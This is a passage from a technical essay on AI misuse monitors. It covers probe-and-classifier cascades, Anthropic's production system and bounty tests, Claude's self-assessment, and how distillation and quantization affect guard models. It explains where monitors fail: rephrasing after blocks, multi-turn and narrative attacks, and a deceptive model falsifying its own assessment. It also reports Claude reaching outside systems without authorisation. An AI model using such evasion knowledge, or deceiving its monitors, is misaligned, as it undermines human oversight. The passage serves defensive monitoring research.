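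Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues conclude that early signals are weak, not that monitoring is useless. They recommend that developers report same-task AUROC alongside the pooled figure and test after a fixed number of turns. Testing "a quarter of the way through" a run reveals its final length, which isn't known during the run. This information alone raised one published predictor's pooled AUROC from about 0.57 to 0.63.

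Knowing which tasks are hard helps an operator decide where to spend computation. When recorded runs were replayed under a tight token budget, choosing tasks by their estimated chance of success and token use solved 162 tasks, compared with 53 for taking them in turn. On runs from a second model, adding an early failure predictor to this method brought no improvement. Stopping runs early helped only when same-task AUROC reached between 0.84 and 0.93, depending on the budget, and the early monitors tested scored 0.50 to 0.55.

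That break-even point is based only on tokens and solved tasks. If a failed run could delete a customer's data, an operator might reasonably accept many more false alarms, especially if an alarm only pauses the agent for a person to check. But using a monitor with a same-task AUROC of 0.50 is no better than pausing runs at random.

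## The case for keeping a large model in the loop

Supporters of keeping a large model in the loop would let a small monitor clear the easy cases and have the large model decide the rest. Most traffic is easy to judge, and any of the monitors described so far would allow a request for a pasta recipe. Mistakes cluster in a small share of conversations, such as those where a security student asks a question that reads like an attack, or where the purpose of a request becomes clear only after ten turns.

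Those who favour keeping a large model in the loop also have a reason to expect its advantage to last. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* argues that recognising misuse is itself a capability, so general models should get better at it as they improve. The title alludes to an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who observed that general methods that use more computation keep overtaking specialised ones. If that holds for monitoring, a student model trained last year will fall further behind with each new release of a large model.

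A large model can also read the policy at run time. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models with 20 and 120 billion parameters. They take a developer's written policy as part of their input and reason about whether a text breaks it. A medical service that decides to allow questions about overdoses can edit one paragraph, and the next verdict will follow the new rule without anyone relabeling 300,000 examples. But the model must process the policy and write out its reasoning for every case, and OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels could still be more accurate.

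Such a model therefore fits best as the second stage of a cascade, where its flexibility helps when the operator loosens a policy but not when the operator tightens it. If a rule is relaxed, the first stage keeps escalating the newly permitted questions and the large model clears them. Tightening a policy still requires retraining the small monitor, which hasn't learned to escalate newly forbidden questions to the large model.

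### The arithmetic of a cascade

Let c₁ be the cost of running the first stage on one conversation, c₂ the cost of the second stage, and e the share of conversations that the first stage escalates. The average cost per conversation is

cost = c₁ + e × c₂

Before they had a working probe, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade from two text classifiers. The first read everything and passed about 10% to the second, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. The first model was about a third as large and as costly as the second. If the second stage's cost per input, c₂, is set to 1, the cascade costs 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 per input, which is less than half the cost of running the second stage on everything. The first stage accounts for 77% of the cascade's cost.

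The formula shows where to look for further savings.

| Change to the cascade | Cost (second stage on everything = 1) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.43 |
| First stage escalates 5% instead of 10% | 0.38 |
| First stage costs half as much | 0.27 |
| First stage costs almost nothing | 0.10 |

Most of the money goes on reading harmless conversations once, in the first stage. Making that stage cheaper therefore cuts the total cost a great deal, while making it more selective barely reduces it, so developers want to use a probe there.

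Accuracy follows a different rule. If the first stage escalates a share r₁ of the harmful conversations and the second stage flags a share r₂ of those it receives, then

recall of the cascade = r₁ × r₂

If the first stage catches 95% of harmful conversations (r₁) and the second catches 98% of those it receives (r₂), the cascade catches 93%. A perfect second stage would raise that only to 95%, because it receives only the conversations the first stage flags. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal test data, and accepted the resulting 10% escalation rate.

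The false alarm rates of the two stages also multiply, which makes the combined rate lower. If the first stage escalates 10% of harmless conversations and the second flags 0.5% of those, the cascade flags only 0.05% of all harmless conversations.

The two stages can also be too different from each other. Suppose each would catch 90% of harmful conversations on its own. The cascade still catches 90% if both miss the same ones, but only 81% if their misses are unrelated, because either stage can let a conversation through. A probe and a text classifier make rather different mistakes, so a cascade that replaces the probe's verdict with the classifier's discards some of what the probe found.

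### Anthropic's production system

The final system in the same paper avoids this by combining the two scores. A linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout each exchange. When its score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the verdict depends on a weighted sum of their logits:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Suppose the probe gives an exchange a logit of 3, the classifier gives it −1, and the system refuses anything above 0. The classifier alone would let the exchange through, but the combined logit is 1.65 − 0.45 = 1.2, so the system refuses it.

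In the shadow run, the probe escalated 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which cleared about 99% of those exchanges and refused the rest, or 0.05% of all traffic. Without the second stage, Anthropic would have had to block over a hundred times as many exchanges, or raise the probe's threshold and miss more attacks.

According to the formula, a system whose first stage uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of inputs needs about 0.055 times the compute of running the second stage on everything. That is an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.43, and the paper measures the same eightfold saving. The earlier cascade itself used 5.4 times less compute than a single classifier reading everything, though only about half of that factor came from cascading and the rest from newer models and better engineering. Together, the two steps mean the production system uses about 40 times less compute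 than the single classifier.

To test robustness, Anthropic paid people to attack each system. The attackers looked for one strategy that would get the protected model to answer eight dangerous questions. A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the questions and the researchers scored each of those answers as at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

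| System | Relative computation | High-risk vulnerabilities | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Single classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

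If the system in the first row added about a quarter to the cost of running the protected model, as Anthropic's first published system did, the one in the last row adds less than 1%. The table shows no sign that this saving weakened security. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system. The one vulnerability they found took 30 hours to find, and they found no strategy that got all eight questions answered at half the detail.

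I'd be more careful with the paper's claim that this system is the most robust of the four, because it depends on a single event.

A system exactly as robust as the plain cascade would have had about a 50% chance of showing at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. Even the system in the first row would have had about a 12% chance. The researchers also changed the questions and the bounties between rounds. Outside the bounty programme, experts with automated tools did find strategies that worked against the plain cascade on every question.

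### When the large model is not the better judge

Anthropic's probe can only clear an exchange or escalate it, while the probe that Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built for Gemini can also classify a prompt as an attack by itself. Their cascade uses two thresholds for the probe's score. A prompt that scores below the lower one passes, a prompt that scores above the upper one counts as an attack, and a prompted language model judges those in between.

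With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, this cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash also gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. But the error bars are wide and overlap for most versions, so the safer conclusion is that the cascade did about as well as Flash for far less money.

A cascade can beat its own judge because the judge isn't better than the probe at everything. The table gives error rates for two large judges and for the probe the researchers selected.

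| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless security questions flagged | 14.1% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Short attack prompts missed | 8.6% | 16.0% | 8.6% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 13.5% | 20.9% | 26.3% |
| Attacks using known evasion techniques missed | 8.7% | 10.6% | 2.4% |
| Attacks disguised in a narrative missed | 20.7% | 33.9% | 42.5% |
| Weighted error over all test sets | 2.04% | 2.21% | 2.64% |

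Flash, the large model, is much better than the probe when recognizing the harm requires following a story or a long exchange. The probe is better at catching known evasion techniques. Past a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash made the cascade worse, because Flash overrode the probe in cases where the probe was right.

Pro, the larger judge, flagged fewer harmless security questions than Flash but missed more attacks of every kind in the table. As the second stage, Flash had a lower error than Pro at every level of cost, even though the researchers didn't count Pro's reasoning tokens in the cost. These models are now old, and a current one would presumably miss less. Operators should still test a judge on their own task before letting it make the final decision.

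Both companies' cascades escalate according to the small monitor's score. This works when the small monitor is unsure but misses cases where it is confidently wrong. *SafeRoute*, a 2025 paper by several of the researchers behind HarmAug, trains a separate router to choose whether a small or large guard model should judge each prompt. The router's training label is 1 if the small guard got the example wrong and the large guard got it right, and 0 otherwise.

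This label marks the prompts where escalation helps, which are those the small guard gets wrong and the large guard gets right. A rule based on the small guard's confidence can waste computation by escalating uncertain prompts that both guards would get wrong. It also fails to escalate prompts that the small guard gets wrong with high confidence, even when the large guard would get them right. In the paper's experiments, the learned router gave a better trade-off between computation and accuracy than confidence-based rules. However, the router is another small model trained on past examples. It can learn to recognize familiar prompts that the small guard gets wrong, but it may fail to escalate a new kind of attack that the small guard also misses.

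### Letting the model judge its own conversation

All these cascades assume that a large judge takes too much compute to run on everything. Most of that compute goes to reading the conversation, which the monitored model has already done. While it writes a reply, the monitored model keeps the intermediate results for every earlier token in memory, in the KV cache. It can reuse them to answer a question added at the end.

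Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe how Anthropic has Claude assess its own conversations for misuse. After each of Claude's replies, the system appends a short instruction that the user doesn't see. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and adds a one-sentence explanation.

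Suppose a conversation is 5,000 tokens long and the instruction and answer together take 40. A separate judge of the same size would process all 5,000 tokens, while a model assessing its own conversation would process only the additional 40, or 0.8% as many. An article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *难怪Claude突然封号！Anthropic自曝：你聊的每句话，它都在后台悄悄举报* (2026), reports an average answer of about 10 tokens and less than 2% extra computation.

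On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false-positive rate. These figures measure agreement with the classifier, so they don't reflect conversations that both models wrongly passed.

The best evidence for using a large model comes from Anthropic's comparison of four model sizes. At a 1% false-positive rate, recall was about 16% for the smallest model, 44% and 53% for the two in the middle, and 96% for the largest.

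Self-assessment is also learned through distillation. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026) describes how a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the safety policies and wrote example assessments, which Claude learned to reproduce. The loss covered only the assessment, so Claude could learn from conversations in which the assistant had complied with a harmful request without learning to comply itself. Reinforcement learning then rewarded a valid format, the right verdict, category and refusal status, and a priority score close to the teacher's.

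The student learned to recognize more than the specific topics in its training data. When the researchers removed all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud, recall on the missing type hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed above 80%. This is an advantage over a small classifier, which would have had little besides those examples to rely on.

Self-assessment did poorly at blocking attacks, though. In a test on 24 tasks, blocking replies based on its verdict reduced the number of successful attacks from 19 to 13. Attackers can see from an immediate block which message was caught, so they can rephrase it and try again. When the system recorded its verdicts without blocking replies, it flagged 21 of 24 test runs.

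Anthropic therefore lets the conversation continue and groups the flags by organisation every night. Grouping also makes a 1% false-positive rate easier to tolerate. An account with 100 harmless conversations would typically get one false flag, and if errors were independent, the chance of ten or more would be below one in ten million. An account with 100 harmful conversations would get dozens of flags. Errors aren't independent, since a security firm's harmless conversations may all resemble attacks. Even so, over half of the offending organisations that self-assessment identified had triggered no other safeguard in the previous month. The drawback is that the harmful reply has already reached the user.

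### What a model can miss about itself

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that self-assessment relies on the same model the attacker has just persuaded. The persuasive prompt is still in the context when the model judges, and the same parameters process it. A small separate classifier understands less, but an attack tuned to the main model may not work on it.

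This objection is serious but probably not decisive when the user is the one misbehaving. Answering a request and classifying it are different tasks, and models often comply with requests that they would call harmful if asked. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* calls this a lack of metacognitive coherence and suggests that simple scaffolding, which would include asking the model a separate question, could make detection much more robust. Anthropic also trained Claude on conversations in which it had already complied. That 21 of the 24 runs were flagged suggests that this works, at least against attackers who didn't know about the assessment. Now that Anthropic has published the method, attackers can try to influence the assessment as well as the reply.

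The harder case is misconduct by the model. Self-assessment can catch some of this, and has recorded Claude taking actions that a user hadn't authorised. But a model that deceived its user could give a false assessment for the same reason. Greater capability wouldn't necessarily help. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more advanced models were no less biased towards their own work and sometimes more so. This is only indirect evidence, because preferring one's own writing is a milder fault than concealing misconduct.

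If the teacher, Mythos Preview, doesn't detect some kind of harm, Claude probably won't either, and the prompted classifier that produced the 78% figure may also miss it. An operator who wants errors to be independent needs a monitor with different parameters and, ideally, different training data.

### More than two stages

OpenAI's monitoring chain for its internal traffic has four automated layers before people respond: probes, a reviewing model, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation.

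The two-stage arithmetic also applies to longer chains. Suppose the probes screen a million transcripts and escalate 2%, and the reviewer passes on 5% of those. The reviewer reads 20,000 transcripts and the agent investigates 1,000, so the operator can spend twenty times as much per case on the agent as on the reviewer without spending more in total, which makes a slow, thorough investigation affordable.

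However, recall falls with each layer. If four automated layers each forward 95% of the true incidents they receive, only 81% reach a person. A developer who reports only how often the first layer raises an alarm would overstate how often anyone acts on one.

An incident may also never enter the chain. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had reached real outside systems during security tests. The first search used an AI agent, covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic noticed these transcripts only while preparing files for METR.

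The company then ran a much broader scan in two stages. The first stage checked roughly 481 million transcripts for web addresses, public IP addresses and other hints that Claude had been online, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. In the second stage, Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

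## How much accuracy compression costs

In a cascade, later stages never check what the small first-stage monitor lets through, so the cascade's performance depends heavily on how well that monitor does alone. Developers can measure the monitor's fidelity to its teacher or its accuracy, which requires labels from a source other than the teacher. A monitor can score well on one measure and badly on the other.

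### Agreement and accuracy

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) showed how loosely a student network's accuracy is linked to its agreement with its teacher. In one experiment, a teacher network learned to sort film reviews into positive and negative, and a student network then learned to copy it. The teacher was right about 79.4% of the test reviews and the student about 80.4%, and they agreed on 86.5%. Because there are only two possible verdicts, exactly one network was right whenever they disagreed, so these figures are enough to work out how often both were right, only the teacher was, only the student was, or neither was.

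| | Teacher right | Teacher wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Student right | 73.1% | 7.25% |
| Student wrong | 6.25% | 13.4% |

The student repeated about two thirds of its teacher's mistakes and avoided the rest, but it made nearly as many new mistakes as it avoided. It therefore scored slightly higher than its teacher's 79.4%, which a perfect copy would only have matched.

Students copy their teachers imperfectly even when they have enough capacity to match them. The researchers also saw this in image classifiers whose student and teacher had identical designs, so the teacher's own parameters would have been a perfect solution for the student. Agreement on test images stayed below 80% even after they added 50,000 synthetic images to the training set. Longer training helped only slightly. In a simplified version of the task, the student matched its teacher almost perfectly only when the researchers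 mixed enough of the teacher's finished parameters into the student's starting parameters. From a random start, training settled on a different and worse solution.

Matching the teacher closely matters more when the teacher is far better than anything the student could learn alone, as a large guard model often is. When Stanton and colleagues distilled a group of networks into a single one, the student's agreement with the group and its accuracy tended to rise together. The student that agreed most was also the best calibrated, meaning that its probabilities came closest to the observed frequencies. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a strong link between agreement and the benefit of distillation even when teacher and student have the same design, though agreement never reached 100%.

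On live traffic, a student can agree with its teacher on most prompts and still miss most of the ones the teacher flags. Suppose the teacher flags 5% of prompts and the student flags 4%. They agree on at least 91% of all prompts, even if they never flag the same one. If they agree on 95%, the student flags only two fifths of the prompts that the teacher flags. A vendor who reports agreement should therefore report it separately for flagged prompts.

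### Choosing a teacher

It seems natural to use the best teacher available, but a better teacher can produce a worse student. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured this effect at Apple on language models with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. Their formula for the student's loss has this form:

student loss = L + g × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

L is the teacher's loss at predicting the next token, N is the number of parameters in the student, and D is the number of tokens used for distillation. A, B, α, β and γ are constants the researchers fitted to their results. The factor g depends on the teacher's loss and on the loss the student would reach without a teacher. It grows as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to imitate.

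A better teacher therefore lowers the first term and raises the second. Improving the teacher helps the student up to a point and then makes the student worse, an effect researchers call the capacity gap. The teacher's size matters only through its loss, so a small, thoroughly trained teacher can be as useful as a large one with the same loss.

Busbridge and colleagues also found that ordinary training catches up with distillation given enough data or computation, and that this takes longer for larger students. Ordinary training is also the better use of computation if a developer would have to train a teacher just to produce one student. Neither limit is likely to matter for monitors, because their developers can usually download a teacher and have few human labels. The constants won't carry over to safety classification, since ordinary text contains the right answer for every next token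 but no safety labels. Still, it seems worth trying a medium-sized teacher alongside the largest one.

### Six students on an ordinary processor

To develop the Brazilian recipe for guards that run without a graphics card, da Cruz Filho and colleagues compared six kinds of student, all trained on prompts that Llama Guard 3 had labelled. The simplest counts words, pairs of words and short strings of letters, and gives each a weight. The largest is a Qwen language model with 0.5 billion parameters. Between them in size are two small networks trained from scratch and two compact encoders, MiniLM and DistilBERT.

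The gold set contains 6,361 prompts whose labels don't come from the teacher. It includes 1,585 harmful prompts for development, 1,176 from a public safety standard called AILuminate, 3,000 with adversarial wording, and 600 harmless ones, many of which look harmful. The table shows 95% confidence intervals in brackets and median times for one prompt on a six-core desktop processor.

| | Parameters | Macro-F1, standard set | Macro-F1, adversarial set | Harmless prompts flagged | Time |
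|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (teacher) | 8 billion | 0.556 (0.524–0.586) | 0.588 | 4.8% (3.2–6.5) | – |
| Llama Guard 3, small version | 1 billion | 0.545 (0.512–0.575) | 0.598 | 11.5% (9.0–14.0) | – |
| Qwen student | 0.5 billion | 0.503 (0.472–0.535) | 0.568 | 3.8% (2.3–5.3) | 128 ms |
| DistilBERT | 66 million | 0.500 (0.468–0.529) | 0.618 | 10.3% (8.0–12.8) | 24 ms |
| MiniLM | 22 million | 0.499 (0.468–0.527) | 0.596 | 20.7% (17.5–23.8) | 8 ms |
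| Word counts | – | 0.529 (0.499–0.553) | 0.533 | 25.2% (21.7–28.5) | 1 ms |
| Recurrent network | 4 million | 0.439 (0.409–0.468) | 0.477 | 20.3% (17.2–24.0) | 1 ms |
| Convolutional network | 4 million | 0.451 (0.420–0.479) | 0.502 | 20.8% (17.7–24.5) | 0.4 ms |

On the standard set, the Qwen student scores about 0.05 below its teacher. Their intervals overlap slightly, but that doesn't show that the two perform equally well. Because both models classified the same prompts, a prompt-by-prompt comparison would detect a smaller difference than comparing two separate intervals can.

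The most surprising result is that plain word counts beat every other student on the standard set. This is due more to the test than to the strength of word counting. All 1,176 prompts in that set are harmful, so a monitor loses points only for missing a prompt or choosing the wrong category, not for flagging harmless text. The word counter flags a quarter of the harmless prompts, which would make it useless for blocking. On the adversarial set, where the wording is less obvious, it does worse than both encoders and the Qwen student.

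The 128-millisecond timing is for a version of the Qwen student quantized to 8 bits, which has a macro-F1 of 0.467 on the standard set, compared with 0.503 for the unquantized version. Quantization therefore lowered the score by 0.036, over two thirds as much as replacing an 8-billion-parameter teacher with a student a sixteenth of its size. With only two virtual cores, the quantized student slowed to 179 milliseconds, while the encoders took 8 and 28.

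Many operators care less about the category than about whether the monitor flags a harmful prompt at all. On the 5,761 harmful prompts in the gold set, recall is 73.6% for the teacher, 70.8% for the Qwen student and 77.1% for DistilBERT. The models rank in the same order by false-positive rate, which suggests that they may differ mainly in how readily they flag prompts. Each used either a threshold of 0.5 or a plain verdict. The Qwen student might catch as many harmful prompts as its teacher if an operator let it flag as many harmless ones.

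### The same figures when harm is rare

In the gold set, nine prompts in ten are harmful, and over 99% of the alarms from both teacher and student are correct. In a service where one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, the same recall and false-positive rates give a very different picture. For the student, the precision formula gives

0.001 × 0.708 / (0.001 × 0.708 + 0.999 × 0.0383) = 0.018

so fewer than two alarms in a hundred are correct. The table shows what would happen to a million prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful.

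| | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmful prompts missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 736 | 264 | 48,300 | 1.5% |
| Qwen student | 708 | 292 | 38,300 | 1.8% |
| DistilBERT | 771 | 229 | 103,200 | 0.7% |

The student would miss 28 more harmful prompts than its teacher and raise 10,000 fewer false alarms. DistilBERT would catch the most harmful prompts but also flag over 100,000 harmless ones. That might be acceptable at the front of a cascade, where an alarm only triggers a second reading, but not in a monitor that blocks prompts.

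These estimates probably overstate false alarms, because the harmless prompts in the gold set are harder to classify than ordinary traffic. They are also imprecise. Across the confidence intervals for their false-positive rates, the student's precision ranges from 1.3% to 3.0% and the teacher's from 1.1% to 2.3%, so the student's lead may be due to chance.

The student would need a false-positive rate of about 0.07% for half of its alarms to be correct. A test with 600 harmless prompts could not confirm a rate that low, because a monitor that flagged none of them could still have an actual false-positive rate of up to about 0.5%.

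### Rare categories

An average over categories can hide a large loss in one of them. The F1 scores below are for the standard set.

| | Teacher | Qwen student | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 0.775 | 0.698 | 0.703 |
| Sexual content | 0.734 | 0.631 | 0.646 |
| Self-harm | 0.684 | 0.542 | 0.671 |
| Hate and defamation | 0.513 | 0.463 | 0.482 |
| Harmful advice | 0.416 | 0.419 | 0.309 |
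| Sensitive information | 0.389 | 0.416 | 0.366 |
| Illicit acts | 0.384 | 0.354 | 0.323 |

The Qwen student loses most on self-harm, the rarest category in the training data, with only about 1,300 examples. Yet DistilBERT learned from the same teacher and almost matches it there, so scarcity alone doesn't settle the matter. (The standard set has only 100 self-harm prompts, which makes both figures rough.)

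Accuracy on rare categories would have fallen far more if the developers had not rebalanced the training. They multiplied the loss on each category's positive examples by a weight equal to the square root of the ratio of negative to positive examples, and capped the weight at 12. For self-harm, the weight is about 8. They also retrained the convolutional network without the weighting to measure its effect.

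| | With rebalancing | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1, standard set | 0.422 | 0.251 |
| F1 on self-harm | 0.573 | 0.196 |
| Recall, all harmful prompts | 48.7% | 26.0% |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 16.7% | 9.0% |

The drop of 0.171 in macro-F1 is much larger than the effect of any other change they tried. Part of it may be a matter of thresholds, though. If the true probability of harm is p, a student trained with weight w should ideally output

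q = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

With w = 8, this reaches 0.5 when p is only 0.11. Rebalancing works much like lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.11, which an operator could do with an ordinary student without retraining it. The experiment kept every threshold at 0.5, so its results don't distinguish this effect from any improvement in what the student learned. A rebalanced student's scores also overstate the probability of harm, which matters if a later stage of a cascade uses them as probabilities.

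Research on image classifiers suggests that distillation itself can lower accuracy on the hardest classes. *Teacher's pet* (Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2021) compared distilled students with identical networks trained on the original labels. On ImageNet, a standard image dataset with 1,000 classes, distilling a network into a copy of the same size raised average accuracy by 0.4 percentage points but lowered accuracy on the ten worst classes by 2.6 points. With a smaller student, the gain shrank to 0.15 points and the loss grew to 3.6.

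A class's rarity was again a poor predictor of whether distillation hurt it. When the researchers made some classes scarce in a simple ten-class dataset, distillation improved the worst class by 4.4 points. Their analysis of a harder dataset suggested that the losses came from the teacher's confident mistakes. A student can learn a rare class from a teacher that recognises it, but where the teacher often made confident mistakes, the student generally did even worse.

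### Mistakes the student inherits

One of the datasets used by da Cruz Filho and colleagues consisted entirely of personal data, so they noticed that Llama Guard often failed to flag it. They added the missing label to all 1,711 examples. Their rule against "safe" labels in wholly harmful datasets caught roughly another 240 errors, of which they relabelled about 150 and dropped 90. Both repairs were possible because the datasets' contents made the right labels obvious. In a mixed dataset, the same errors would have stayed in the student's training data.

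The repairs made little difference to the scores. Without them, the convolutional network's macro-F1 was 0.021 higher on the standard set and 0.013 lower on the adversarial one. Both differences are probably noise. The same kind of network scored 0.451 in the main comparison and 0.422 in this experiment, so scores may vary by a few hundredths between training runs.

Student models copy their teachers' labeling patterns as well as their errors. Llama Guard assigned two categories to only 13 of nearly 26,000 harmful prompts in the commercially usable part of the training data. The Qwen student never assigned two categories to a prompt in the gold set, even though its output format allows it.

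Over the whole gold set, every model does badly on harmful advice, from the small networks up to the teacher, with an F1 of around 0.2. The researchers infer that the category is badly defined, since models of such different sizes are unlikely to share a weakness. They may be right about the definition, which covers both bad medical advice and advice on committing a crime. But the students all learned from the labels of one teacher, Llama Guard, so they would also be likely to fail if Llama Guard can't recognise harmful advice. Results from another developer's guard, trained on other labels, would be better evidence.

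In *Teacher's pet*, Lukasik and colleagues set the balance between the teacher's label and the true label separately for each class, so that the student relies less on the teacher's labels where they are unreliable. This improved the weak classes and largely preserved the average gain. *Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance* (2022) instead changes the training objective of the teacher, the student or both to give more weight to the classes with the highest loss. A developer of monitors could use either method, but would need some independently labelled examples of every category, including the rare ones.

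### What pruning and quantization lose

Shrinking a model directly can do similar damage. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 image classifiers at each level of pruning and looked for classes whose accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the average.

| Compression | Accuracy on ImageNet | Classes affected, of 1,000 |
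|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – |
| Half of the weights removed | 75.9% | 170 |
| 90% of the weights removed | 72.6% | 637 |
| Quantized to 8 bits | 76.5% | 119 |

Some classes gained accuracy, but the losses in other classes were larger on average. The images on which pruned and unpruned models disagreed were hard to begin with, and some had doubtful labels. The unpruned model got only 40% of them right, and human reviewers judged the official label wrong or inadequate for a fifth of them, compared with 9% of other images.

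The damage may also come from a poor pruning method. *Input-Layer Starvation* (Biswas, 2026) studied detectors that watch network traffic for 33 kinds of attack. Removing 80% of the weights from every layer of one detector cut its accuracy by 16 points and its macro-F1 from 0.542 to 0.271. Performance became materially worse on 17 of the 34 traffic classes. The detector still flagged attacks, but it often misidentified the kind, and its false-alarm rate doubled.

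The loss on rare attacks came from the first layer, which has only 192 weights. Pruning left it 38, and nearly half of its filters lost all their input. When Biswas left that layer unpruned or chose the weights to remove across the whole network, macro-F1 fell by only about 0.01, so most of the loss was easy to avoid while keeping the model small.

For language models, the evidence on rare material is mixed. In *Saying, Not Knowing*, Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) asked quantized models to define 429 rare English words. At about 2.6 bits per weight, models with under 2 billion parameters lost between 20% and 67% of the definitions they had got right before quantization, and they lost more on rare words than on common ones. One model could no longer define "dirge" but still used it in fluent sentences, including one about taking "a dirge through Europe". A guard model with the same fault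 could fail to recognise drug slang. At 4 bits per weight, a common default, models with at least 1 billion parameters showed no significant loss.

Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, found the opposite pattern for facts. In models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, compression removed a larger share of the correct answers about well-known people and things than about obscure ones. Singh and colleagues see no conflict, because these models were larger and the popularity of a subject isn't the same as the rarity of a word. Since compression doesn't always affect rare material most, a developer has to test which material it affects.

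Studies more consistently find that compression changes uncertain answers most. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites research in which quantization switched 5% to 13.6% of answers between right and wrong while overall accuracy fell by less than 2%. It also cites a study of social bias in which uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) describes earlier work in which accuracy losses occurred mostly in cases where the full model was already unsure. This is expected from rounding, which shifts each score slightly and so changes the verdict only when the score is near the threshold.

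That is fairly good news for a cascade, which escalates middling scores anyway. The exceptions are more worrying, because a cascade that escalates only low scores would fail to escalate some wrong answers. Wu and colleagues found that even mild compression made 22% to 35% of previously correct answers on one test wrong, and the models' median confidence in those wrong answers was still around 0.4 to 0.6. Not every compressed guard loses accuracy, however, as the English results in *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* show.

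### When a student beats its teacher

Several of the students in the papers reviewed here outscore their teachers, and some of them are in fact more accurate. A teacher's scattered mistakes are hard to imitate because they follow no pattern, so a student may learn the general rule without the mistakes. The student may also have had information that the teacher lacked, such as true labels for part of its training data. HarmAug's student probably owed much of its lead to such labels.

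A student's lead over its teacher can also come from chance variation in the test. The Qwen student flagged 23 harmless prompts and its teacher flagged 29. Whether that difference is real depends on the harmless prompts where the two models disagree. If only the teacher flagged b of them and only the student flagged c, chance alone typically produces a difference of about √(b + c). Here b − c is 6, which is at least twice the typical chance difference only if the models disagree on no more than nine of the 600 prompts. That is unlikely, since the student missed at least 163 harmful prompts that its teacher caught. The results support the paper's claim that its student raises fewer false alarms than the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard, but not that it raises fewer than the teacher.

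DistilBERT beats the teacher on the adversarial set, 0.618 to 0.588, but that set contains no harmless prompts, so false alarms can't lower the score. DistilBERT flags 10.3% of harmless prompts, more than twice the teacher's rate. A fair comparison would lower the teacher's threshold until it also flagged 10.3% of harmless prompts, then count how many harmful prompts each model caught.

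## Whether a small monitor holds up when inputs change

A student that nearly matches its teacher on a test set can still fail in use, because the test set stays fixed while the traffic changes. Prompts get longer when people paste in whole code repositories. Conversations run to many turns, and a harmful purpose may appear only in the last few. New users write in other languages or raise topics that the developers never collected examples of. An operator may revise the policy, so that the same text needs a different label. Some users study the monitor and reword their requests until one gets through, and no monitor described here fully withstands this. These changes affect every kind of monitor, but a probe must also keep working when the monitored model is updated.

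### How Google DeepMind tested its probes

Kramár and colleagues tested their Gemini probes against several of these changes at once. They trained the probes on 3,175 examples, none of them long: 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short harmless ones and only 41 attacks spread over several turns.

Every test set differed from the training data. The ordinary harmless prompts were about 33,000 coding requests from a different Google product. The researchers made long harmless inputs by surrounding coding requests with whole software repositories, for an average length of over 900,000 tokens. They made long attacks in a similar way, placing a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. Other sets contained multi-turn attacks, attacks altered with published evasion tricks, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story. A second model checked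 that the story versions still drew harmful answers.

The researchers chose each probe's threshold with the weighted error described earlier, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5 and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. They trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest weighted error on separate validation data, which contained only short, single-turn prompts. The weighted error also ranks the finished probes on the test sets. (Applied to the published error rates, these weights give Gemini 2.5 Flash about 3.1%, while the paper prints 2.04%, so the separate error rates are the safer guide.)

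### Why long inputs defeat an averaging probe

The table gives the results on long inputs. Only one of the probes had trained on any.

| | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
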